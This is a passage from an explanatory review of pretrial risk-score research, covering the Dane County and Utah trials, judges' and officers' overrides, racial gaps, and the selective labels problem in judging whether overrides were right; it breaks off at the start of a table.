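Their evidence of poor prediction is that people scored as high risk for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. The comparison covers everyone who spent at least one day out of jail before the case ended, which could make the PSA look worse than it was. People with high scores were more likely to face cash bail, and some of them probably spent weeks in jail, where they had little chance to miss court as the study measured it. A fairer test would account for how long each person was free.

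Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would miss court or commit a new offence after one bail decision but not after a stricter one. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

If the 5% figure is roughly right, the trial had almost no chance of detecting an effect on new arrests. If the printout leads to cash bail for 13 more people in every 100, as it did at a new-arrest score of 5, and cash bail prevents a new arrest for 5% of them, then 0.65 fewer people per 100 defendants would have a new arrest. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 70,000 hearings in each group, and the trial probably had fewer than 3,000. Across all scores the effect would be even smaller, because the printout also led to more signature bonds for low-risk people.

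The size of the bail seems to matter, though. The rates below come from Imai, Jiang and colleagues' data and combine both groups. "Missed court" means at least one missed court date in the same case, and "new arrest" means at least one arrest or citation for a new offence before the case ended.

| Commissioner's decision | Cases | Missed court | New arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 1,410 | 31% | 29% |
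| Cash bail of $1,000 or less | 262 | 33% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 219 | 15% | 14% |

People with small cash bails missed court about as often as people with signature bonds, who had nothing to pay up front. People with large bails missed it half as often, probably because many of them couldn't pay and stayed in jail. These rates don't isolate the effect of bail, since the commissioner chose who got which kind. But at a new-arrest score of 5, the printout mainly led the commissioner to replace signature bonds with small bails, and judging by these rates, that would probably make little difference to how often people missed court.

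Imai, Jiang and colleagues estimated that, whatever the commissioner decided, 67% of defendants would attend court and 20% would miss it. A small cash bail would be enough to get another 6% to attend, and the remaining 7% would need a large one. The 6% is close to Griffin and colleagues' figure of 5%, but the 7% suggests that their explanation applies better to small bails than to large ones.

Estimates like these compare people who look alike in the data but got different decisions. The commissioner sometimes heard about a defendant's job, family and time in the county, which the data didn't include. If he set cash bail for people who seemed riskier for such reasons, they would have behaved worse than similar-looking people with signature bonds even without cash bail. The comparison would then understate bail's effect, so the true share of people who respond to bail could be higher than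 5%.

A simpler explanation for the flat arrest rate, whatever the PSA's accuracy or the effect of bail, is that the printout changed few decisions. It raised agreement by only about six decisions in every 100. Even if better decisions often prevented misconduct, changing so few, some towards cash bail and some away from it, would have little effect on the totals. The flat arrest rate is therefore very weak evidence about whether the scores were accurate.

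### Learning from one case to the next

Hanson saw the printout in half of his cases for two and a half years. He told Greiner and colleagues that he had become better at guessing its contents when he didn't have it, though he usually couldn't be certain, because staff searched more records than he could. If he used those guesses in the other half of his cases, his agreement with the PSA's recommendations would have risen there too, and the 5.6-point difference would understate how much the PSA changed his decisions.

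Repeat defendants gave the scores a more direct way to influence hearings where they weren't shown. The researchers assigned each case separately, so someone arrested twice could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. A commissioner who remembered the person might also remember the scores. Imai, Jiang and colleagues, and later Ben-Michael and colleagues, avoided this problem by using only each defendant's first case in the trial.

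Imai, Jiang and colleagues also tested for learning across defendants by checking whether the share of cases with a printout on one hearing date was related to the commissioner's decisions on the next. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.71), but the test was weak. By their calculation, it would reliably detect an effect only if going from no printouts to printouts in every case almost tripled the odds of a harsher decision on the next hearing date. They also tested for a change from one hearing date to the next, whereas Hanson described a skill that he built up gradually.

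Researchers could test whether the commissioner gradually learned to anticipate the recommendations by checking whether agreement in cases without a printout rose over the 30 months. Because all the PSA's inputs come from official records, they could also calculate scores for people arrested before the county adopted the tool and see how often the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendations then. Assigning whole agencies instead of individual cases, as Virginia's evaluators did, reduces the problem of such learning.

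### One commissioner, the lawyers and supervision

One commissioner made most of the decisions, so the trial measures his habits more than those of judges in general. Judges' responses to recommendations differ widely across New York's boroughs and Kentucky's regions, and another commissioner might have followed every recommendation or ignored the printout. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the PSA more or less readily, and tests how the trial's estimates would change. The simulation can show how much the choice of judge might matter, but measuring how real judges respond requires trials with more judges.

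The printout may also have affected decisions through the lawyers. Commissioner Hanson ordinarily ordered a signature bond when the prosecutor agreed to one, so a prosecutor who saw a low score and stopped asking for cash could have changed the outcome before Hanson gave the score much thought. The lawyers usually got their copies only minutes before the session, so they had little time to use them. Still, the 5.6 points measure the printout's effect on the hearing as a whole, and Hanson's own reliance on it may explain only part of that effect.

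The results for new arrests and missed court dates are harder to interpret because the printout also affected supervision. Commissioners rarely set a level of supervision when they referred someone to the county's pretrial services office. When they didn't, the office used the recommended level in cases with a printout and its own judgment in the others. The results therefore combine the effects of different bail decisions with the effects of different supervision, and a benefit from one could hide a harm from the other.

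Dane County was also an unusual place to test the tool. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, the county provided a public defender at every first appearance, and the commissioner was already ordering signature bonds in three-quarters of cases. The county had begun texting reminders of court dates too. As in Travis County, a tool that encourages release had limited room to make a difference.

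### A similar trial in Utah

The A2J Lab set up similar trials elsewhere, including in Iowa's Polk and Linn counties. The January 2024 summary included no Iowa results, only a promise of a combined report later. Figures from a trial in Utah appeared in June 2026 in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a new way to design risk scores.

The Utah trial avoided some of Dane County's problems. It covered 9,855 cases in four counties. The researchers assigned defendants rather than cases, so someone who was arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges made the first bail decision alone, from files on a screen, without a hearing or lawyers.

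Judges in Utah matched the recommendation in about 42% of cases without the PSA and 48% with it. That increase of about six points is close to Dane County's, although the agreement rates are far lower. No lawyer took part in the Utah decisions, so the increase must have come from the judges' own response to the PSA. That makes it more plausible that Hanson was also responding to the printout himself, not just to prosecutors who had read it.

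In Utah, the average decision also changed, unlike in Dane County. Utah judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and about 24% when they did. The tool recommended release without cash bail for roughly two-thirds of defendants, so judges who moved towards its advice mostly became more lenient. In Dane County, the recommendations were more often stricter than the commissioner, and he responded to them by becoming stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

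Assigning defendants instead of cases doesn't stop judges from learning the tool, however. The same Utah judges decided cases with and without the PSA, so they too may have used what they learned from it in cases without it.

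## Which judges override, in which cases and why

Utah judges who had the PSA departed from its recommendation in about half of their cases. Court data can show which judges departed and for which defendants, but rarely why. Researchers have therefore interviewed judges and the pretrial officers who advise them.

### What an override record contains

An override record contains the recommendation, the judge's decision and sometimes a reason. In Kentucky the reason could be as short as "flight risk", which doesn't show whether the judge doubted the score or accepted it and wanted to be stricter anyway. According to The Intercept, the state did not oversee how judges used the scores.

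DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. They could not reliably count how often decisions matched the recommendations because the cities lacked consistent data.

Comparing recommendations with decisions also doesn't show whether the judge read the score. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One said she gets the reports as the clerk calls the case. Another said that when he hasn't had time to prepare, he opens the file and goes straight to the number. A court's data can therefore include decisions by judges who studied the report and by others who saw only one line of it.

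The data usually leave out the lawyers' arguments too. In three of Esthappan's four counties, judges said a shortage of public defenders often left defendants without a lawyer. A judge who heard only from the prosecutor might override a recommendation that she would have followed if a defence lawyer had told her about the defendant's job. The data would record her override but not the lack of a defence lawyer.

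### When an officer has already changed the recommendation

The recommendation that reaches the judge sometimes differs from the tool's. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, most of them pretrial officers, supervisors and analysts. Of these, 48 worked in Virginia, where she also visited eight jurisdictions. She spoke to only one judge there, so her study is mainly evidence about officers.

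A Virginia officer who disagrees with the tool can enter a different recommendation in the state's case system and explain it in a short paragraph. State guidelines limit these changes to 15% of recommendations. In the 2013 trial of the Praxis table, officers departed from it in about 20% of cases. An officer can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation alone and describing "aggravating" circumstances in the report, which may persuade the judge just as well.

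Officers can also change the recommendation by changing the answers that go into the score. In one Virginia agency, one officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week and another required at least 30, so the two would give different answers for a defendant who worked 25. Another officer told Riley that when someone is close to the cutoff, "I will go back and play with it", meaning the answers on employment and drug history. The recommendation usually stays the same, but when it changes, the officer sometimes keeps the new answer if it seems legitimate.

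Suppose the tool would have recommended release on the officer's original answers. The table shows how the case would appear in the data.

| What the officer does | What the judge does | Judge compared with officer | Judge compared with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends against release and gives a reason | Refuses release | Match | Harsher departure |
| Recommends against release and gives a reason | Grants release | More lenient departure | Match |
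| Changes an answer, so the tool recommends against release | Refuses release | Match | Match |
| Changes an answer, so the tool recommends against release | Grants release | More lenient departure | More lenient departure |

In the last row, the judge appears to have overridden the tool, although she made the decision it would have recommended based on the original answers. A researcher could correct for the formal changes in the first two rows, because the system records them. Correcting for changed answers would require the original answers, which the data may not include. Riley's interviews show that such changes happen, but not how often.

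Officers often said they departed from the tool because they feared blame. One said that in rape cases he recommended against release whatever the tool recommended, because he would rather "let the judge override me" than have a later crime traced back to the pretrial agency. The 2013 data fit this account, since officers who departed from the table nearly always advised against release. If the judge assumes that the officer's advice is a neutral estimate of risk, perhaps neither of them will correct for this caution. Reports from one agency instead carried a disclaimer that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

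Other officers considered dangers that the tool doesn't predict. One advised against releasing homeless people who used heroin daily because she feared they would die of an overdose. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, so her reason has nothing to do with whether its prediction is right.

Some defendants have no recommendation because nobody interviewed them. Officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff said defendants had refused interviews to avoid having to arrange them. A public defender told Riley that courts then hold the apparent refusal against the defendant. Studies of how often judges follow recommendations leave these cases out, although the missing score may have affected the judge's decision.

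Kentucky has less room for this kind of variation, because staff in state-run call centres calculate the PSA from records. But its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and Riley points out that they can use these reports to encourage a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### Black and white defendants with the same risk

Kentucky's 2011 law gave everyone at low or moderate risk the same recommendation, so researchers could check whether judges followed it equally for Black and white defendants. Albright, who first studied this in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, in the Kentucky Law Journal, describes a racial gap among moderate-risk defendants after the law. The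 moderate label covered scores from 6 to 13 points, which left judges a lot of room for interpretation.

A statewide gap like this can arise because the same judge treats Black and white defendants differently, or because Black defendants more often come before strict judges. The invented figures below illustrate the second possibility. Each court has one judge and 100 moderate-risk defendants.

| Released without money bail | Court A | Court B | Both courts |
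| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendants | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28% |
| White defendants | 4 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 52% |

The judge in Court A releases 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, and the judge in Court B releases 60% of each. Across the two courts combined, the release rates of Black and white defendants still differ by 24 percentage points. If Court B became this lenient only after the law and Court A didn't change, the law would have widened the statewide gap.

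Differences between places probably mattered in Kentucky, since Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Her finding doesn't rule out unequal treatment by individual judges, because she measured detention, while Albright studied departures from the recommendation against money bail. A judge could set money bail more often for Black defendants without changing how many stayed in jail, if most of them managed to pay.

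If the gap comes from strict courts, getting those courts to follow more recommendations would narrow it. If it comes from individual judges, someone would need to compare how each judge treats defendants with the same score. Kentucky judges decided by phone without seeing the defendant, so any unequal treatment by the same judge would have to come from the defendant's name, the officer's account of the case or what the judge already knew about the person.

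Albright's CV lists the 2019 study under "resting papers", separately from her current working papers, so she may no longer be developing it. In violent felony cases, New York judges also departed from release recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

### Judges facing an election

Researchers can use elections to test whether fear of blame affects overrides, because election dates are unrelated to how dangerous a defendant is. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

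The quick return to normal fits a temporary fear of being blamed for a bad release. It is hard to explain if the judges had learned something about the tool or changed their minds about risk. But the pattern doesn't show that the recommendation itself had more influence, because a judge who became stricter with everyone before an election would also agree with more recommendations to detain. Such a judge would also depart more often from recommendations to release.

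Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The small change in misconduct is weaker support for that conclusion than it may seem. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 10 of every 100 defendants, and a judge detains four of those 10 in normal times and seven before an election. If one of the three additional people would have missed court or been arrested, the misconduct rate would fall by one percentage point. If the rate started at 20%, a researcher would need about 25,000 cases in each period to detect that drop reliably. A small change in the overall rate could therefore mean either that the additional detentions prevented little misconduct or that there were few of them.

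### When a reason adds information

A judge who has information the tool doesn't use may have a good reason to override it. A fact adds information if it changes the chance of misconduct among people with the same score. If the score already accounts for the fact properly, a judge who also weighs it counts it twice.

Two hypothetical defendants each score 9 points on Kentucky's old checklist. The first has another open case (7 points) and has missed court before (2). The second has no open case, but has missed court before (2), has no settled local address (2), no means of support (1), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug use (2). If the points are right, the two are equally likely to miss court or be arrested. A judge counts the open case twice if she knows both scores but is stricter with the first defendant because of that case.

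Kentucky judges heard only the word "moderate", though, so an open case was more informative to them. Anyone with an open case had at least 7 points, and most people with a record had more, so an open case suggested a score in the upper part of the moderate range. A judge who considered it was partly inferring the score, which the officer hadn't given her.

Whether a judge who cites a fact is counting it twice also depends on the tool, because tools score different facts. The next table compares Kentucky's old checklist with the PSA factors that DeMichele and colleagues list.

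| Fact a judge might mention | Kentucky's old checklist | PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another open case | Counted | Counted |
| Missed court dates | Counted | Counted |
| Prior convictions | Counted | Counted |
| Unsettled housing | Counted | Not counted |
| No job or other support | Counted | Not counted |
| Drug use | Counted | Not counted |
| Violent current charge | Not counted separately | Counted in the violence flag |
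| Victim's fear of the defendant | Not counted | Not counted |

A judge who worries about a defendant's housing may be adding information in a court that uses the PSA, which does not consider housing, but is probably counting it twice in New York, where the Release Assessment already covers it.

### The charge and the person

It would be risky to rely on judges' own accounts of how often they follow recommendations without checking them against data. In a 2019 national survey cited by Esthappan, 79% of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Yet the median judge in Kentucky overrules the recommendation to release about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The survey wasn't limited to Kentucky, so both figures could be right.

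Of the reasons judges override, the seriousness of the charge fits the data best. Most of the judges in Esthappan's study thought it acceptable to depart from a score that didn't match their view of the charge's seriousness. One judge described extended magazines, which let a gun hold more ammunition than usual, as "straight up killing machines". Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was arguing for release based on a low score, and order detention because the defendant had an extended magazine. New York judges similarly followed release recommendations far less often in weapons cases than in assault cases.

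In New York, a violent felony charge is a poor reason to be stricter about court attendance, because people released on such charges return to court more often than others. Where judges are allowed to consider danger, a serious charge could justify a stricter decision even if it doesn't change the chance of misconduct. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who thinks a wrong release is four times as bad as a wrong detention will release people with a risk of up to 20%. If a gun charge makes her think a wrong release is nine times as bad, her limit falls to 10%. She would then detain someone with a 15% risk on a gun charge and release someone with the same risk on a shoplifting charge, even though she accepts both scores.

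That reasoning assumes that a person charged with a serious offence would do something equally serious if released. It also does not justify an override where the local table already gives stricter recommendations for violent charges, because the judge would be adjusting for the charge a second time.

Details about the person or the incident are more likely to be new information. Judges told DeMichele and colleagues that in domestic violence cases they wanted police reports, the victim's statement and an assessment of how likely the violence was to become lethal. The PSA uses none of these, and some judges considered overriding it when a victim was afraid. One judge said he would override it when he knew a defendant had mental health problems.

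This reason is hard to test because the data usually leave out the details judges say they rely on. The evidence of double counting in New York concerns facts in the data, such as past warrants and housing, so it doesn't apply to a victim's statement that only the judge has read.

Judges sometimes override a recommendation to be more lenient without disputing the risk. Defendants who are repeatedly in court on public nuisance charges often score very high for risk of missing court. One judge was inclined to override recommendations against releasing them because she thought jail was counterproductive. She could agree that they would probably miss court and still want a different response, such as treatment.

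In another case, a judge in Esthappan's study dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. All four tools in the study counted both age and prior record, so the judge may have been undoing part of a correct calculation. But a tool that counts a conviction from 30 years ago the same as a recent one would exaggerate the risk, and then her override would take into account something the tool missed. The PSA separates missed court dates in the past two years from older ones, but its list of factors doesn't separate recent convictions from old ones.

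### Distrust of the tool

Some judges doubted the information that went into the score. One pointed out that some of it came from defendants themselves and that their full criminal history wasn't always available. Judges in one of Esthappan's counties barely knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and were more sceptical of them than judges elsewhere. Riley's officers defined employment in different ways, which suggests that such doubts are sometimes reasonable.

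However, distrust can't explain the direction of overrides. A judge who has no confidence in a score does what she would have done without it, which may be stricter or more lenient than the recommendation. That would be consistent with departures being mostly stricter in New York's felony cases and mostly more lenient in the southeastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied.

Some judges worried that criminal records partly reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, or that scoring people on employment and education penalises some groups unfairly. Judges who acted on this concern would override high scores more often for Black defendants. But in New York and Kentucky, judges were less likely to follow lenient recommendations for Black defendants than for white ones, so any such correction was too small or too rare to reverse the overall pattern.

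Other judges trusted the tool but thought they could improve on it. One guessed that judges alone are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. DeMichele and colleagues didn't test this guess, which could be true only if judges mostly overrode the tool when it was wrong.

### Blame and justification

Judges openly said they feared publicity. In one county they referred to a rule named after the local newspaper. One judge defined it as not wanting to be in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. Like Albright, Esthappan argues that judges risk blame for a bad release but not for being too harsh. The election study supports the idea that such fears affect decisions, and so does Albright's finding that Kentucky judges became more lenient when the legislature recommended leniency.

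Esthappan also cites a 2023 study by Angelova and colleagues, which found that judges more often made decisions harsher than the score suggested after an unrelated released defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Judges learn almost nothing about the next defendant from that arrest, so these overrides add no information about the risk, though they may protect the judge.

A score can also help a judge defend a decision she has already made. One judge told Esthappan that when a victim wants someone locked up, he sometimes points to the score to justify release. In hearings Esthappan watched, judges often began by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they used phrases such as "despite the risk score" and then gave their own view of the case. Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punishment, but the clearest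 example in the article is a judge using one to justify leniency.

Judges who liked the PSA similarly told DeMichele and colleagues that they recommended it for less experienced judges but tended to see it as confirming what they had already decided themselves. The trials in Dane County and Utah found that showing judges the score changed some decisions, so the tool does not always just confirm a decision already made. But most Dane County decisions matched the recommendation even without the printout, which fits the judges' account.

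Courts could learn more by asking judges to enter a provisional decision before they see the score. The record would then show which judges changed their minds and which had already decided, as well as which overrides came from judges who considered the recommendation and kept their original decision.

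## What makes a score or an override wrong

Knowing why a judge overrode a recommendation isn't enough to tell whether she was right. People who call a score "wrong" may mean that the estimated probability was inaccurate, that the recommended action was a bad choice given that probability, or that the defendant behaved differently than the score suggested. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

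### A bad estimate, a bad recommendation and a bad outcome

Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 20% chance of missing court, local policy recommends release, and he misses court. The estimate may still be right, because a 20% risk means about 20 of every 100 people like him will miss court. The recommendation may have been right too, since the alternative was to jail all 100, including the 80 or so who would have attended.

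One missed court date is weak evidence about whether a risk estimate is right. If a researcher initially thought the true risk was equally likely to be 20% or 40%, the missed date would raise the probability that it was 40% from a half to two-thirds. Checking the estimate properly requires many people with the same score. If their true risk is 20%, there is about a one-in-three chance that three or more people in a group of ten will miss court, but only about a 1% chance that more than 230 in a group of 1,000 will.

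Goh and colleagues found that in New York City, 90% of the people whom the Release Assessment recommended for release on recognizance (ROR), and whom courts released, attended every court date. Some people will miss a date even in a group with a high chance of attending, so a single failure to appear doesn't show that the recommendation was a mistake.

Political arguments about bail often start from a single outcome. WXXI News' *Blakeman touts 'dangerousness standard' in setting bail, claiming crime is up* (2026) describes a Rochester man who stabbed his partner to death shortly after his release on recognizance on a charge of choking her. State senator Pamela Helming thought her bill to hold more people before trial would have saved the woman, "but we'll never know for sure." Whether the judge made a mistake depends on what she knew at the time and on how often people released in similar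 circumstances do something violent. As a rough starting point for that rate, WXXI News' *Bail reform remains major issue in NY governor's race* (2026) reports that across the state from 2021 to 2025, about 20% of people released without bail were arrested again before their case ended, and about 2% were arrested for a violent felony.

An override can also be right when the score is correct for the group, because a judge may have a better estimate for a particular person. Suppose the tool gives 100 people a 20% risk, but the 50 who have family nearby have a 10% risk and the other 50 have a 30% risk. The tool's figure is correct for the 100 as a whole, but a judge who knows which people have family nearby can improve on it.

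### How costs decide which decision is the mistake

If 100 people each have a 20% risk of missing court, releasing them all leads to 20 people missing court, while detaining them all means 80 needless detentions. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the better choice depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with a needless detention. This table uses one needless detention as its unit of harm.

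| A missed court date is | Cost of releasing all 100 | Cost of detaining all 100 | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As bad as a needless detention | 20 | 80 | Release |
| Four times as bad | 80 | 80 | Either |
| Ten times as bad | 200 | 80 | Detain |

Two judges can therefore agree on the 20% and still each think the other's decision is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe stricter judges as accepting more needless detentions to avoid bad releases, and more lenient judges as doing the opposite.

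The two harms also fall on different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes this point about loans, where the lender loses money on a default and the applicant suffers from a needless refusal. In bail, needless detention harms the defendant, while misconduct mostly harms victims and the courts.

Counting the share of "correct" decisions still involves a value judgment, because it treats detaining someone who would not have been arrested again and releasing someone who would as equally bad. If 5% of defendants would be arrested again, a judge who released everyone would be right 95% of the time. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Strictness alone then can't make a judge look better or worse than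 the algorithm, and any remaining difference reflects how well she picks whom to release.

Researchers also have to decide what a correct decision is. For Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues ask how the person would behave on a signature bond. They count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well, and a signature bond as a mistake if not. This gives every case a clear answer in principle, but a decision can be correct as a prediction and still achieve nothing, as when someone pays cash bail and misses court anyway.

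### Why court records can't show who was right

Nobody observes how a person in jail would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a "label" in machine learning is the recorded outcome that a tool tries to predict, and the judge's decisions determine which defendants have one.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people. The judge follows it for 70 and detains the other 30. Of the 70 she releases, 7 (10%) miss court. The table shows four possibilities for the 30 she detains.

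| Of the 30 detained, would have missed court | Rate among the 30 | Rate among the 70 released | Total if she had released all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 7 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 12 | 40% | 10% | 19 |
| 30 | 100% | 10% | 37 |

If 3 of the 30 people she detained would have missed court, she did no better than picking 30 names at random. If 12 would have, the people she detained were four times as risky as those she released, so she recognized a risk that the tool's scores didn't reflect. The court's records are the same in every row, with 30 people detained, 63 who attended court and 7 who missed it.

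Even if the true number is 12, the overrides prevented 12 people from missing court and needlessly detained 18, so they were worth it only if a missed date is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless detention. If the number is 3, a missed date would have to be more than nine times as bad. A judge who thought it was ten times as bad could defend those random overrides, but by the same reasoning she should have detained the other 70 as well.

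Without further assumptions, the records show only that between 7 and 37 of the 100 would have missed court if the judge had always followed the tool. D'Amour explains that the width of this range depends on how often the human refuses someone the tool would accept, which happened in 30 of the 100 cases here. So the more often a judge is harsher than recommended, the less we can learn from her records about whether she should be. This seriously limits the evidence from New York's violent felony cases, where judges often refused ROR to people recommended for it.

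Overrides are easier to check when the judge is more lenient than the tool. If a judge releases 20 people whom the tool recommended detaining, and 5 miss court, following the tool would have meant 15 needless detentions. D'Amour found the same imbalance when he helped a lender compare a model with its loan officers. He could check the loans that the officers had approved and the model would have refused, but not the reverse.

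One way to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released is to assume they would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac did this when they simulated what would happen if Virginia judges followed the sentencing tool. In the example above, the assumption gives a 10% rate for the 30 detained people, or 3 missed dates, so the overrides look no better than chance. But that result follows directly from the assumption, which implies that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score.

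*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates of this kind may be badly biased, because judges probably use information that nobody records. The bias would disappear if the unrecorded things judges reacted to, such as a defendant's manner, predicted nothing, but the records can't show whether that is true. Newer statistical methods have the same limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results only by assuming that detained and released people with the same recorded facts would behave alike, and gives a range without that assumption.

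Money bail makes it harder to tell which defendants' outcomes are missing. In Dane County, some people paid their cash bail and went free, while some with signature bonds stayed in jail because immigration officials or another authority had asked the jail to hold them. A defendant who pays also has a financial reason to return to court, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, so his attendance doesn't show whether he would have returned on a signature bond.

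Missing outcomes can make the score wrong. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a tool built from observed outcomes learns only about people whom a human selected. Suppose judges release homeless defendants only when a relative promises to bring them to court, and nobody records the promise. Most of the homeless people they release will attend, so the tool will rate homeless defendants in general as low risk. A judge who detains a homeless defendant without such a relative may be correcting an error in the score, but a validation study of released people would not reveal that error.

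Researchers can learn more where courts assign cases to judges almost at random, because lenient judges release some of the kinds of people strict judges detain. They can also learn from a trial that randomly withholds the score, like Dane County's.

### When the judge has another lawful aim

A departure is a prediction error only if the judge was trying to predict the same thing as the tool. A tool that predicts only missed court dates might recommend release for ten people who have each threatened a witness. If a judge detained all ten and all of them would have attended court, a study of court attendance would count ten mistakes, even if she had prevented several assaults.

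Whether the judge acted lawfully depends on her jurisdiction. Under the federal rules described in the Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, a judge need not release someone on a promise or an unsecured bond if that would endanger another person or the community. Nearly all states also let judges consider danger, according to WXXI News, so New York's focus on whether defendants will return to court is unusual.

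New York's statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*, requires a judge to assess the risk of flight and choose the restriction needed to "reasonably assure" a return to court. But it also requires the judge to consider any violation of a protection order, any history of using or possessing a gun, and whether the charge alleges serious harm. Goh and colleagues note that amendments in 2022 applied these three factors to all cases, although some factors on the statute's list may be unrelated to court attendance. They read the law as allowing a judge to set bail because of such a factor only if it bears on whether the defendant will return.

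The state's highest court reinforced the focus on flight in October 2025, when it ruled that a judge abuses their discretion by failing to make an individual finding about flight risk and explain the choice of restriction, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2025). Under the New York State Unified Court System's guidance, *Reasons for a Securing Order*, judges may also consider circumstances outside the statutory list if they are relevant to flight. The arraignments that Goh and colleagues studied ended in 2023, so their data can't show the ruling's effect. If courts now record the reasons in a usable form, researchers could begin to separate departures based on court attendance from departures based on danger.

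Even a New York judge who considers only flight is predicting something slightly different from the Release Assessment, which estimates the chance that a defendant will attend every court date. The tool counts someone who oversleeps, misses a hearing and comes in the next morning as a failure, though he hasn't really fled. A judge could reasonably release a person the tool rates as likely to miss a date if she thinks he will turn up soon afterwards.

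Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, wants New York to let judges consider dangerousness. A judge who detains a man only to protect the man's partner now misapplies the law. If the law changed, the same decision would be lawful, even though the man's score and what he would do if released would be the same.

A judge who overrides a recommendation because she thinks someone is too dangerous to release is still making a prediction, and it can be wrong. Suppose she can identify people who are five times as likely as the average released New Yorker to be arrested for a violent felony. Only about 10% of them would be arrested for one. That risk may justify detaining them if the feared harm is grave enough, but her judgment needs testing against violent incidents, just as a score for missed court dates needs testing against attendance.

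Some detentions involve no prediction by the judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants may be ineligible for release if police arrest them for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order. Counting such cases as overrides would overstate how often judges disagree with the tool.

### What a new arrest measures

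Studies that track new offences usually count arrests, because nobody has a full record of crimes. Victims leave many offences unreported, and police resources vary from place to place. An arrest can also be mistaken. Bernadette Rabuy of the New York Civil Liberties Union told WXXI News that "charges are just charges", and that courts dismiss many cases.

If 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, but police arrest half of those offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. A judge who treated the two groups alike would seem to be ignoring a difference in risk, even though both groups offend at the same rate. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, as some judges who distrust the scores fear,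 an override that corrects for the extra arrests could look like a mistake in the same way.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because the court itself records attendance and the count doesn't depend on policing. But attendance doesn't measure danger, so a study limited to it can't evaluate a judge's decision to lawfully detain someone to protect a victim.

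Counting every arrest equally is also a problem, because most new arrests in New York aren't for violent felonies. By that count, a judge who prevents one serious assault but releases two people who are later arrested for shoplifting does worse than a judge who prevents the two shoplifting arrests but not the assault. Angelova and colleagues therefore also test judges' decisions against missed court dates alone, against new violent offences alone, and against a measure that weights each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

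## Whether overrides caught what the score missed

In one large mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode a risk tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. Angelova and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 90% of these judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people, starting with those the tool scored as lowest risk. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same main figures. The study is the most direct evidence on whether judges override in the right cases, but its claim that most judges' overrides are no better than chance is much weaker than its other claims.

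### The city, the tool and the overrides

The court's judges work rotating shifts to set bail day and night. The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, involving 27,503 defendants and 62 judges.

The city built its own tool. Like the PSA, it scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, whatever their other score, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins in person or by phone.

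Judges generally decide before the hearing, using a written report that contains the tool's scores, its recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also gives details the tool ignores, such as the defendant's race, a description of the charges, and whether the person is homeless or has a phone. Pretrial officers can add concerns, and in 8% of cases they recommended departing from the tool, nearly always towards detention. The defendant appears by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and a prosecutor almost never attends. So the researchers could see most of what the judge knew, which is rare in studies of bail.

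| | Stayed in jail | Released | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
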